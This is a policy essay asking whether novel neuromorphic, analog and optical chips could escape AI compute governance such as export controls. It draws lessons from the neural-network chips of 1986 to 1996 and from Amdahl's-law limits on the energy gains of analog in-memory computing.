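# Will Novel Chips Escape Compute Governance? Lessons from Early Neuromorphic Hardware

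## The claim that new chips will escape control, and what it assumes

Compute governance is the practice of steering AI development by controlling, tracking or setting conditions on the chips and data centers it needs. The best-known example is American export law, which since October 2022 has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The European Union uses computing power more mildly, as a threshold in its AI Act, which puts extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) noted that the Chip Security Act, a bill against the diversion of American chips to foreign adversaries, was moving through Congress in April 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*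 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, with a draft treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth, outside a monitored facility.

These measures developed around accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks faster than general-purpose processors can. Today's accelerators are mostly GPUs and similar digital chips. A recurring objection is that a chip of some unusual design will prove so efficient or so different that the controls stop working.

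### Why chips look governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI development depends on data, algorithms, computing power and the people who combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost, and nobody can recall a published method. Chips are physical objects, and the paper argues that computing power has four properties that make it useful for governance.

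Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and its building needs permits and a large grid connection. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at process nodes (manufacturing generations) of 10 nanometers and below. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC's most advanced production depends on.

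The concentration supports the other three properties, since a government that can watch a handful of firms knows roughly where the chips went. It can then see who is building large systems, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules by cutting off supply. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the argument as far as treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

Control over computing may not last. Sastry and colleagues say it works best when a given capability takes a great deal of computing, when computing is expensive, and when large amounts of it require a large data center. Better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken all three conditions every year. According to the summary of *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with one of that paper's lead authors, the approach has perhaps a decade or two before a home computer can do what once took a supercomputer.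 So far, the computing power behind notable models has grown fast enough to offset this. It doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years, so the most capable systems kept needing the largest clusters. The fear is that a novel chip might weaken these conditions suddenly instead of gradually.

Sastry and colleagues addressed that fear in a footnote. They wrote that neuromorphic chips are mainly useful for inference (running a model after training) and probably still need the silicon supply chain in the short term, while optical computing "remains mostly speculative". That was a reasonable summary in February 2024, but it is not enough to rely on in late 2026. Lightelligence, a Shanghai firm that combines optical and electronic computing, listed in Hong Kong in April 2026, and its shares rose roughly 380% on the first day, according to The Next Web's *China opens its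 first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026).

### What the chips compute

A neural network's computation consists mostly of sums. Each artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a stored number called a weight and adds up the results, giving w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on. Multiplying one input by its weight and adding the product to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs needs 16 million of them, one for each weight. Between layers, the network also applies some simpler functions. CSIS's *Controlling Light*, an essay from a Washington think tank, puts matrix multiplication, which is these sums done in bulk, at over 90% of the operations in running the networks behind language models. Training uses the same arithmetic, then works backward through the network to calculate how each weight should change, and repeats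 this over a very large body of data.

A digital chip represents every number as a string of bits and multiplies with transistors that act as on-off switches. Digital CMOS, the standard silicon technology for such chips, gives the same answer each time, to whatever precision the designer chose. Much of the time and energy goes to moving data rather than to arithmetic. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) explain in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* that memory usually sits millimeters to centimeters from the circuits that calculate, and that moving weights across that distance takes both time and energy.

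Analog chips compute with physical quantities such as voltage and current. If a voltage represents the input and the conductance of a small component represents the weight, then the current through the component is their product, by Ohm's law. Currents that flow into a shared wire add up, so a grid of these components can compute a whole neural network layer in one step. Optical processors do something similar with light. Analog computation loses precision because components differ slightly from one another and drift over time. The chip also needs converters, circuits that turn digital values into analog ones and back, which use additional energy and area.

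In-memory computing reduces data movement by doing the arithmetic inside the memory array that holds the weights. It usually uses the analog grid, as in IBM's research chip HERMES. Neuromorphic chips are inspired by nerve cells. In many of them, the neurons exchange brief pulses called spikes, and a circuit works only when a spike arrives, which saves energy if most neurons are silent most of the time. These categories overlap. Intel's Loihi 2 is neuromorphic and entirely digital, and engineers often count HERMES as both neuromorphic and analog.

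### Four links in a chain

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that export controls based on compute thresholds "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips". Their main evidence is a test of IBM's NorthPole chip on a language model with 3 billion weights. Sixteen NorthPole cards produced about 42 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each watt, roughly 73 times the 0.58 produced by an H100.

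The ratio compares NorthPole cards handling 28 requests together with an H100 serving one at a time, the setting that gives the fastest reply. In that setting, a GPU fetches the model's weights from memory again for every token; with many users, it would spread each fetch over all of them. The test also measured inference, whereas the European threshold counts the operations used in training. An ordinary model of this size needs about 3 billion multiply-accumulates per token on any chip. NorthPole performs them more efficiently, but they can still be counted.

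To get from a result like this to the conclusion that controls will fail, four things have to be true:

1. The chip delivers its gain on whole tasks, and not only on the operation its designers set out to speed up.
2. The gain survives until the product ships, when buyers will compare it with the mainstream chips of that date.
3. Manufacturers can make the chip, and developers can program it, at the scale frontier AI needs.
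4. The chip then lies beyond the controls.

The conclusion depends on all four links, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who gave each link a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about a 6% chance. At 80% per link, it would be about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a striking laboratory result can be sound and still have little bearing on policy.

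Announcements tend to address the first link, and often only part of it. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) compares an in-memory chip for modeling brain structures with the A100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* (Shepherd, 2026) is about an image generator. The differences are smaller when Katti and colleagues compare several chips in a common unit. The H100 performs 5.65 trillion operations per second per watt, the neuromorphic SpiNNaker2 6.4, and Loihi 2 about 15. Peak ratings like these may understate the efficiency of chips whose strength is skipping unnecessary work, but the largest gap among these three is about threefold, far below the gains of several hundredfold or more in the announcements.

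The present evidence on manufacture and programming is even less favorable. Katti and colleagues, who advocate the technology, write that most neuromorphic chips run models trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware, and they think these chips are unlikely to work alongside GPUs in data center racks in the near term. Nearly all the neural-network chips of 1986 to 1996 lost to ordinary processors, which is a reason to take the middle links seriously.

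### Four meanings of escape

"Beyond the controls" can mean several things. A chip may fall outside the legal definition because the rule measures quantities that do not reflect what the chip can do. A country may be able to make the chip without the controlled supply chain, so refusing to sell it machines or finished chips has no effect. A dangerous project may need so few chips and so little power that its owners can hide it. Or inspectors may know where the chips are but have no instruments that can show what the chips are computing.

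A gap in a definition is probably the easiest of these to repair. The US export rules of 2022 left room for legal workarounds, and regulators rewrote them in October 2023. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that the new text covered the relevant chips and that smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. Smuggling is also a serious problem, but novel chips don't create it.

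An escape from the supply chain is harder to undo by redrafting the rules. In July 2026 the Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin presented the DF1000, a digital chip that stacks memory on top of its processing cores and needs only a 14-nanometer process. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company rates the chip at 520 trillion operations per second in a number format common in training, and expects shipments by the end of 2026. The H100, already several years old, reaches 989 trillion in a format with the same number of bits. A buyer free to choose would have little reason to take the DF1000 for its speed alone, but a buyer whom export law shuts out of the market compares it with whatever else is available at home and may find it attractive. The second link is therefore weaker protection against this kind of escape than against the others.

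Hiding a project requires more than energy efficiency. By Katti and colleagues' figures, matching the peak rate of one H100 would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips. Together they would draw about 264 watts instead of 700, but they would use more than four times the area of silicon, and this leaves out the wiring between them. A 25-megawatt cluster would need a hundredfold power saving across the entire system to reach 250 kilowatts, roughly the load of a supermarket. Developers working openly could use the same saving to train something a hundred times larger, so the hidden project might still trail the frontier, but what it builds could already be dangerous.

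Monitoring raises a more technical difficulty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes schemes that would read the H100's built-in counters of operations and memory traffic, or recognize AI work by the share of multiply-accumulates among all instructions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed records of their computations. But an analog grid that produces a whole layer's sums in one physical step executes no multiply-accumulate instructions to count. Checking a declared job by running it again is also harder if noise changes the answer slightly each time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that the sources of such variation it identified could be controlled without much new research, but noise in an analog circuit comes from the physics of the device and may be harder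 to remove than variation caused by software. Designers could build other meters for these chips, but somebody would have to commission them in advance.

### The cost of being wrong

If chips do change enough to escape current controls, and governments have dismissed the possibility, they may keep inspecting one kind of data center while the dangerous work moves to another. Scher and colleagues concede that enforcing their treaty might become "substantially more difficult" under a new approach to AI that needed fewer chips. Governments that noticed the change late would still need years to put new safeguards in place. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls for familiar hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the chips in use had them.

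The opposite error is to give up working controls because of a press release. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* complains that analysts of export controls "fixate on the flicker of every new development". Start-ups seeking money and governments facing restrictions both have reasons to make their announcements sound decisive. When a photonic computing laboratory opened in Shanghai in June 2026, The Next Web presented it as a strategic way around American controls, but the laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, spoke of "fundamental scientific challenges" and a lack of mature software.

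*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that each additional control mechanism is likely to strengthen adversary countries' incentive to build an alternative computing ecosystem. If so, the chance of a break depends partly on policy, and a state could still fund a challenger too weak to win in an open market.

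## What became of the neural-network chips of 1986 to 1996

Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s after they had been out of favor for more than a decade. The physicist John Hopfield proposed a model of memory based on the physics of magnetic materials, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized back-propagation, the backward calculation used to train networks. Training a large network could take days on the computers of the time. Clark Lindsey recalls in *Neural Networks in Hardware* that people commonly assumed neural networks would need special hardware, probably analog, before anyone could take advantage of them.

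Dan Hammerstrom, who designed one of these chips, distinguishes three approaches in his later history of them, *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures* (2007). Some engineers built analog chips with the algorithm more or less wired into the silicon. Others built digital chips with many small processors, specialized for neural networks but still programmable to some degree. A third group used off-the-shelf processors, especially digital signal processors (DSPs), which manufacturers already sold in quantity for handling sound and other signals. The third approach won because its chips served many markets and so had manufacturing volume and existing software behind them.

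The chips below are the best documented of a larger group. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer engineers, lists 17 neural-network platforms from American, European and Japanese organizations, in addition to those in a 1988 table. It also mentions optical machines from Caltech, Hughes Research Labs and Mitsubishi.

### The analog chips

Carver Mead and his students at Caltech developed the most admired analog technique. Mead kept transistors at voltages too low to turn them fully on, where they pass only tiny currents but can still amplify a signal. Transistors in this "sub-threshold" state are slow, but Mead saw that nerve cells are slow too, and that a circuit can compensate by having many slow parts work at once. Because the signals stayed analog throughout, the circuits also needed no converters between analog and digital. One of the group's first chips, the silicon retina,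 was an image sensor that adjusted its sensitivity from place to place and picked out edges. The group later built a silicon cochlea.

These circuits used very little power. *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (UC Berkeley, 1997) reports that a 51-channel silicon cochlea consumed a few microwatts, low enough to run for years on a watch battery. The Berkeley team also connected three of its analog hearing chips to speech recognition software and tested the combination on 13 words spoken over the telephone. The error rate was 4%, compared with 2% when the best conventional software prepared the sound, and background noise made the analog version much worse. The researchers thought the comparison somewhat unfair, since hundreds of people had spent decades tuning recognition software to conventional inputs. That is a reasonable point about the technology's potential, but a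 customer in 1997 would have had to use the same software.

The technique had its greatest commercial success in the first laptop touch pad, a Synaptics product that had little to do with neural networks. Analog circuits suit a touch pad well because it has to sense a continuous physical signal cheaply and on little power. Synaptics also used the technique in other products, including a character-recognition chip that *Neurocomputing hardware* (Hammerstrom and Rehfuss, 1993) gives as one of its three examples of commercial neural-network chips.

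Mead also influenced Intel. An Intel veteran quoted by the Computer History Museum recalled that his colleague Bruce McCormick came home from a recruiting trip to Caltech in the winter of 1987–88 with many ideas for testing neural networks on Intel's memory technology, after a conversation with Mead. In 1989 Intel announced the ETANN (electrically trainable analog neural network).

The ETANN had two grids, each with 80 inputs and 64 outputs, for 10,240 weights in all. It stored each weight as a charge on a floating gate, the insulated part of a transistor where flash memory also stores data. Both grids computed their analog sums at once, in about 5 microseconds, so the chip performed just over 2 billion multiply-accumulates per second, or "connections" per second in the usual unit of the period.

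The multipliers were not quite linear, and their results shifted with temperature and supply voltage. Engineers could partly correct for this by running the network on the chip itself during training, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights until the answers came out right. The weights then compensated for that particular chip's flaws. Mark Holler, the Intel engineer who led the published work on the ETANN, considered this a strength of the design. It presumably helps less when the temperature changes after training, or when a manufacturer wants to load one set of weights into thousands of chips.

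Intel's ETANN chip had few customers. The museum mentions at least one attempt to build a missile seeker around it. The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* reprints a magazine column, written after a visit to the developers, that includes the remark "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing". Intel eventually retired the chip and moved to a digital design.

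### The digital chips

Intel developed that design, the Ni1000, with Nestor, a small neural-network company in Rhode Island. The chip stored up to 1,024 example patterns, each a list of up to 256 numbers, and measured the distance from a new input to each one instead of calculating weighted sums. Each pattern covered a region around itself, and an input received the label of the closest pattern. Training started with large regions and shrank them whenever they produced a wrong answer. The method worked well for sorting inputs into a few dozen categories, such as letters and digits.

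Park, Buckmann and colleagues (1993) presented the chip for Intel and Nestor in *A 40,000 Pattern/sec Recognition Accelerator with Learning Capability*. At that speed, comparing each input with 1,024 patterns of 256 numbers takes about 10 billion elementary comparisons a second, roughly the figure Hammerstrom gives. The press reported 20 billion, which counts each comparison as two operations. The Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995), a magazine issue in which several makers described their own chips, gives 16.5 billion for a slower clock. An editor's note in the same issue gives 25 billion, about two and a half times Hammerstrom's figure.

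The same issue describes a mail sorter that used the Ni1000 to read postal codes. In theory the chip could classify 143,000 characters per second on this task, but its circuit board could not deliver data that fast. The sorter handled up to 50,000 pieces of mail an hour, or about 14 a second. Canadian postal codes have six characters, so it needed to read about 83 characters per second. According to the editor's note, a scanner based on Intel's ordinary 486 processor read about 30 handwritten characters per second. If printed codes were no harder to read than handwriting, a mainstream chip three times as fast would have been enough.

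Intel gave up the business in 1994, as the chip was reaching the market. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported that Nestor had taken over sole rights and that Intel would keep making the chips, which would cost between $500 and $1,000 each. Nestor had worked on neural networks for 19 years without making a profit and expected to make one soon. In a later annual report, Nestor described itself as a seller of risk-management software and traffic systems.

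Hammerstrom's own chip, CNAPS, came from Adaptive Solutions in Oregon. It held 64 small processors, each with 4 kilobytes of memory, that all ran the same instruction at once on different data. Each processor handled one neuron in a layer and stored that neuron's weights in its memory. A controller broadcast the layer's inputs one at a time, and each processor performed one multiply-accumulate per input. A layer with 100 inputs therefore took about 100 steps, whether it had one neuron or 64.

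The processors on the CNAPS chip used whole-number arithmetic of 16 bits or fewer, which kept them small enough to include spares and so reduce manufacturing costs. CNAPS was one of the largest processor chips of its time, at about an inch on each side, and a chip that size nearly always has a flaw somewhere. Adaptive Solutions put 80 processors on each chip and switched off the faulty ones, so it could sell any chip with at least 64 that worked. Hammerstrom estimated that the spares roughly doubled the performance a buyer got for the money.

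Hammerstrom gives the top speed of the CNAPS chip as 1.2 billion multiply-accumulates per second, about 1,000 times that of the fastest workstation of the day. But 64 processors running at 25 million steps a second would perform 1.6 billion, the figure in a table from around 1990. The comparison with workstations also depends on its assumptions. In the navy's magazine, Hammerstrom worked through a network with 256 inputs, 128 neurons in the middle and 64 outputs, and concluded that CNAPS would run it about 600 times faster than a workstation. Those layer sizes imply about 41,000 connections, which lowers the ratio to roughly 370. The ratio also compares clock cycles, so a workstation with a faster clock would narrow the gap further.

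Before Adaptive Solutions had sold anything, Tech Monitor reported that Inova Microelectronics, the firm responsible for fabricating its chip, had gone out of business, and that Adaptive Solutions had hired four of Inova's staff and was negotiating directly with the foundry. The first system shipped in December 1991. About two years after the launch, the company introduced a smaller model that cut the entry price from $55,000 to $35,000. It now advertised the machine as a cheap parallel computer because, as Tech Monitor put it, neural networks were "less fashionable".

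CNAPS did find users. Scan-Optics, a maker of character-recognition systems, signed a deal worth up to $2.5 million over two years, according to Tech Monitor. *Artificial neural networks in hardware* (Misra and Saha, 2010) records that physicists used CNAPS boards to filter data from the H1 particle-collision experiment. One of the best-selling products was an accelerator card for Adobe Photoshop, which did not involve a neural network. But Tech Monitor described Adaptive Solutions as "still in great need of applications" when the company bought a stake in a French software firm to get the firm's character-recognition program converted to the chip. In September 1996, Adaptive Solutions (1996) reported to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that it had designed portions of a successor. By then, Hammerstrom writes, desktop processors had improved so much that customers stopped buying.

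Whereas CNAPS worked best on networks that fitted into the small memories on its chips, Siemens's SYNAPSE-1 kept the weights in separate memory chips, which had room for much larger networks but delivered data more slowly. To compensate, its designers divided every matrix into blocks of four rows and four columns and used each number four times after fetching it, so the same memory could keep four times as many multipliers busy. An array of eight processors reached about 5 billion connections per second. The design worked only for calculations that could be written as one matrix multiplied by another, which most neural networks allow. SYNAPSE-1 still lost out to ordinary microprocessors and DSPs.

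IBM's ZISC, the "zero instruction set computer", was similar to the Ni1000 but simpler and cheaper. Each chip had 36 neurons with up to 64 inputs each, and engineers could link chips together to store more patterns. *IBM's Zero Instruction Set Computer* quotes company literature that recommended it for recognition tasks "which generally require super-computers". Laser Focus World's *Silicon neural networks learn as they compute* describes a 1994 partnership between IBM in Paris and a small Californian company, which sold the chip on boards holding up to 16. ZISC outlasted its better-known rivals and in 2007 was still the main product of General Vision, a firm in Petaluma, California.

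Universities built machines too. MANTRA I, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, arranged up to 1,600 very simple processors in a square grid and passed numbers between neighbors, a design that several of today's accelerators share. The Berkeley team designed a more general processor called T0, built more than 50 systems around it and distributed them to researchers. Four T0 boards together could train a network with 5 million weights at over a billion weight updates per second. The team wanted to find out whether networks with millions of weights were useful, and it did so without needing commercial success.

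### What people expected at the time

Much of the press was enthusiastic. Tech Monitor's report on the 1991 launch of CNAPS said neural networks were "beginning to crawl out of the lab" and repeated the company's claim that the system ran back-propagation more than 100 times faster than a Cray 2 supercomputer. The press release, *Adaptive Solutions Announces CNAPS System* (Haynes, 1991), promised learning 1,000 times faster. In 1993 Tech Monitor wrote that if neural networks were ever to become more than a laboratory curiosity, the Ni1000 "should provide the breakthrough". Start-ups had multiplied before any of this hardware was on sale, and Colin Johnson's *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S* reported dozens of them.

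Specialists were often more careful. According to its foreword, a study for DARPA (1988), the same Pentagon agency under its earlier name, would weigh the "enthusiastic visions" of believers against the doubts of their critics. Holler raised the most telling doubts, although he was promoting a chip of his own. Around the end of 1990, he compared nine designs, including the ETANN and CNAPS, in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems* and noted that nobody had yet demonstrated any of them in a real application.

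Holler's main criticism was that the chips were fast but had too little memory. He divided each chip's connections per second by its number of weights to find how many times per second it could use each weight. He estimated this figure at about 100 for the brain, compared with about 195,000 for the ETANN and millions for a chip from AT&T. Speech, vision and handwriting need answers only at a human pace, so most of that speed would be wasted, and a network of 10,000 weights was too small for the hard problems. He thought researchers needed a machine with 10 million weights that ran at only 1 billion connections per second, half the speed of the ETANN. He called the existing chips "supersonic slugs" and doubted they would make neural-network chips a big business soon.

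By the mid-1990s there was plenty of hardware to test. *Survey of neural network hardware* (Lindsey and Lindblad, 1995) covered digital, analog and hybrid chips, plug-in cards and complete neurocomputers, most of them commercial. *Special-purpose digital hardware for neural networks* (Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn, 1996) reported tests of two such machines on a small problem. After a reasonable amount of programming the networks learned well, but most training runs were either slower than on an ordinary workstation or only moderately faster. The test was limited, and small problems tend to favor workstations, but Ienne had helped design MANTRA I and had no obvious reason to play down special hardware.

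The makers remained hopeful. A year after Intel left the business, Nestor's engineers wrote in the navy's magazine of customers' "dramatic success stories". Hammerstrom wrote that his team had "no regrets about the major decisions" in CNAPS and listed only minor improvements for the next version. The issue's editor, Joel Davis, conceded that analog networks were hard to mass-produce and to keep working across a range of temperatures and voltages, but suggested that these problems could be solved.

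### How the chips ended

The table lists the designs and their outcomes. The last column gives the cause that the makers or later surveys identified or, if they identified none, the most likely explanation based on the record.

| Chip | Year | Type | Claimed advantage | Fate | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mead's sub-threshold circuits (Caltech, Synaptics) | Late 1980s onward | Analog | Very low power; no converters | Successful in another product: laptop touch pads | Well suited to sensing; little use for larger recognition tasks |
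| ETANN (Intel) | 1989 | Analog | Over 2 billion connections per second | Withdrawn | Sensitive to temperature and voltage; awkward to train; few applications |
| Ni1000 (Intel and Nestor) | 1993 | Digital | 40,000 patterns per second | Intel left in 1994; later overtaken | Narrow function; mainstream chips improved |
| CNAPS (Adaptive Solutions) | 1991 | Digital | 1.2 billion multiply-accumulates per second; learning 1,000 times faster | Overtaken by about 1996 | Desktop processors removed most of its lead |
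| SYNAPSE-1 (Siemens) | 1992 | Digital | About 5 billion connections per second | Overtaken | Microprocessors and DSPs improved |
| ZISC (IBM) | 1994 | Digital | Cheap real-time recognition | Surviving in a niche in 2007 | Simple and inexpensive |
| MANTRA I (Lausanne) | 1993 | Digital | Up to 1,600 processors in a grid | Remained a research machine | Built for research |
| T0 (Berkeley) | Mid-1990s | Digital | Over a billion weight updates per second on four boards | Used by researchers in over 50 systems | General design; no need for a mass market |

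These chips did not all leave the market for the same reason. Intel withdrew the ETANN because of defects in the chip itself, which slower progress in desktop processors would not have fixed. CNAPS worked as designed but lost its customers when cheaper alternatives became good enough. The Ni1000 is harder to classify. Hammerstrom counts it among the chips that mainstream processors overtook, but Intel stopped selling it before it was clear whether it could compete, and press reports from the time give no reason beyond a change of mind.

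### The makers' explanations

Hammerstrom's main explanation is the steady improvement of mainstream processors, which he and his colleagues called the "silicon steam roller". Adaptive Solutions had anticipated this improvement and tried to stay ahead of it, but it came faster than the company expected. By 1996 Intel was about to add instructions to its desktop processors that handled several small numbers at once, much as CNAPS did. Lindsey, who did not make these chips, likewise writes that the growth of conventional computing power let neural networks succeed as software, while special hardware had only modest commercial success.

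A second explanation is Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a task left unaccelerated limits the speed-up of the whole. Designers had raised this problem before the chips failed, so it is less likely to be a self-serving excuse. Hammerstrom cited the law in 1995 as the reason for making CNAPS flexible. The Berkeley team had reached the same conclusion at the start of its project, when it found that speech recognition programs spent much of their time on work outside the neural network. The team therefore abandoned narrow neural hardware for the more general T0. CNAPS failed despite its flexibility, so avoiding the problem was evidently not enough to keep a chip in business.

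The third reason was weak demand. Hammerstrom writes that the neural-network methods of the period did not scale well to very large networks, the only ones that would have made full use of special hardware. Ordinary processors were generally fast enough for the networks people wanted to run. This reason is the most specific to that period, because developers have since learned to get better results from larger networks and now buy accelerators by the tens of thousands.

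Hammerstrom himself warned against concluding that specialized chips never pay. In 2007 he cited DSPs and graphics processors as counterexamples, which sold in high volume and had software built up around them over many years.

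## Why a large gain on one operation becomes a small gain for the system

Amdahl's law, which the designers of CNAPS and T0 already had in mind, puts a ceiling on what any specialized chip can do for a whole task. It therefore bears directly on the first link in the argument that new chips will escape control. In symbols,

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original running time that the new chip can speed up, s is how many times faster it runs that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole task. The rest of the task, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

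Hammerstrom gives the example of a speech recognition program. If a special chip runs 20% of the program 1,000 times faster, the program takes 0.8 + 0.0002 of its old time, so it runs only 1.25 times faster overall. A more flexible chip that runs 80% of the program just 20 times faster leaves 0.2 + 0.04 of the old time, a speed-up of 4.17. Making the first chip infinitely fast would barely help, because the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the program that the chip speeds up. The remaining work is often mundane, such as moving data in and out, reformatting it, and turning the network's output into a final result.

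The same formula works for energy if p stands for a share of the original energy. If arithmetic uses 40% of a system's energy (an illustrative figure), a chip that did the arithmetic with no energy would still leave the other 60%, so it would cut the total by at most a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. A processor can save time by fetching its next data while it is calculating, but it still uses the full energy for both. The brain is an extreme case. Katti and colleagues cite estimates that its gray matter runs on about 3 watts, of which communication takes 1.67 and computation only 0.05. On those figures, eliminating the energy used for computation would save less than 2%.

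A new kind of chip may also add work, such as converting between digital and analog values. If the improved operation used a share p of the original energy and now uses s times less, and the added work uses energy equal to a share c of the original total, the gain for the whole system falls to 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + c). Announcements usually report s, but p and c often affect the system's gain more.

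### Moving the weights

In-memory chips save arithmetic energy and also avoid moving the weights. *Analog in memory computing for large language model inference opportunities and challenges*, an overview from IBM, identifies memory capacity and data movement as the main bottleneck for language models. The accelerated share p can therefore be much larger than 40%, depending on how the competing GPU is used.

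*SMART-AIMC* (2026) models the energy needed to read off-chip memory as 3.97 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. By a rough calculation, fetching a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights then takes about 250 millijoules. A GPU serving one user needs this much energy for every token. With 64 users, it can use each weight 64 times per fetch, which reduces the energy to about 4 millijoules per token. The arithmetic adds roughly 3 to 6 millijoules per token at the H100's peak rating, depending on whether the chip can use a shortcut that skips zero weights.

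*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) reports that an analog in-memory circuit from IBM and the memory maker Micron performed 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. At that efficiency, one pass through the same 8 billion weights would take about 4 millijoules. That is nearly 70 times less energy than the GPU uses with one user, but only about half as much as it uses with 64. The first ratio is close to NorthPole's 73-fold advantage, which came from the same kind of comparison. The calculation ignores everything except the weights and their arithmetic, and GPUs rarely reach their peak ratings, but it shows that the number of users assumed for the GPU can affect the result more than the choice of chip does.

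The energy saving also depends on whether the model's weights fit on the chip. An analog chip that has to reload them from outside spends energy on the same transfers as a GPU. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100, provided the model fits on the hardware.

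Chip area used to be a severe problem. The two earlier IBM chips in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison hold at most about 66,000 weights per square millimeter, so a model with 8 billion weights would need as much silicon as roughly 145 H100s. The new circuit sits on a stack of flash memory cells and holds 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, which reduces the requirement to about two H100s. This may be the most important advance in recent analog hardware. A model with a trillion weights would still need the area of about 240 H100s, and the output of each layer would have to travel from chip to chip. Analog arithmetic does not make that network cheaper. Cooling does not reduce the saving in the same way, because it falls roughly in line with the heat the equipment gives off.

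### Converters and the price of precision

Converters can use more energy than the analog arithmetic. *Memristor-based adaptive analog-to-digital conversion for efficient and accurate compute-in-memory* (Hong, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites one design in which the output converters account for up to 87.8% of the energy and 75.2% of the chip area. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) treats an older analysis of the ISAAC architecture as the standard reference. In that analysis, the converters and other circuits around the array use roughly half of the energy.

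Better converters help, but Amdahl's law limits the gain for the whole system. Hong and colleagues designed a converter that is 15.1 times as energy-efficient as leading alternatives, and in simulated systems it reduced the energy overhead by at most 57.2%. Even if "energy overhead" means the energy of the entire system, the gain is only 2.3-fold. The law also applies inside the converter. *SimSkip* (2026) models a method that avoids about 48% of the comparisons a converter makes but saves only 27% of its energy, because some of the circuit's energy use is fixed and deciding what to skip takes energy.

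Once converter overhead is small, the main overhead comes from other parts of the system. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) lists converter overheads of 4.7% to 84% for four fabricated chips and reports 3% for its own design in simulation. In the paper's simulation of a whole system running a small image classifier, buffers and wiring dominated both time and energy.

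Converters use a lot of energy mainly because they have to be precise. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels a converter must distinguish, so the random voltage caused by heat, called thermal noise, must be halved. On a capacitor, the square of this noise voltage is inversely proportional to the capacitance. Halving the noise therefore takes four times the capacitance, and charging the larger capacitor to the same voltage takes four times the energy.

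This fourfold rule applies only when thermal noise sets the limit. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) puts the crossover to that regime at about 10 bits. It models the energy of a common type of converter as proportional to N + γ4ᴺ, where N is the number of bits and the constant γ makes the two terms equal at the crossover. By this formula, going from 8 to 10 bits multiplies the energy by 2.3, and going from 10 to 12 multiplies it by 8.6. A digital multiplier's energy grows only with the square of the number of bits. The paper concludes that analog in-memory computing makes sense mostly up to 8 bits.

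Eight bits would be enough for many neural networks if their numbers were evenly spread, but language models produce occasional values far larger than the rest. If all the inputs to an array share one scale, that scale must cover the largest value, which leaves few levels for the others. Rojkov and colleagues propose a circuit that scales each number separately. In their energy model, the circuit lowers the required converter resolution by at least 1.5 bits, and by more than 6 bits under the difficult conditions found in language models.

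Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, list several sources of error besides the converters. Programming leaves each memory cell slightly off its target, repeated readings of the same cell differ, temperature changes the conductances, and voltage drops along the wires. In some materials the conductance also drifts after programming. The errors vary from chip to chip. *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) warns that drift can invalidate a fixed division of work between analog and digital circuits within hours.

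These problems resemble the ETANN's sensitivity to temperature and voltage, but they may not be permanent. TrendForce's *Chinese Research Team Breaks Precision Record with New Analog In-Memory Computing Chip* (2025) describes a chip from Nanjing University that represents weights by the relative dimensions of its devices instead of by their resistance. Its typical error was about 0.101% of full scale and stayed below 0.16% at both −78.5 °C and 180 °C. Reaching such precision in a memory dense enough for a language model will be harder.

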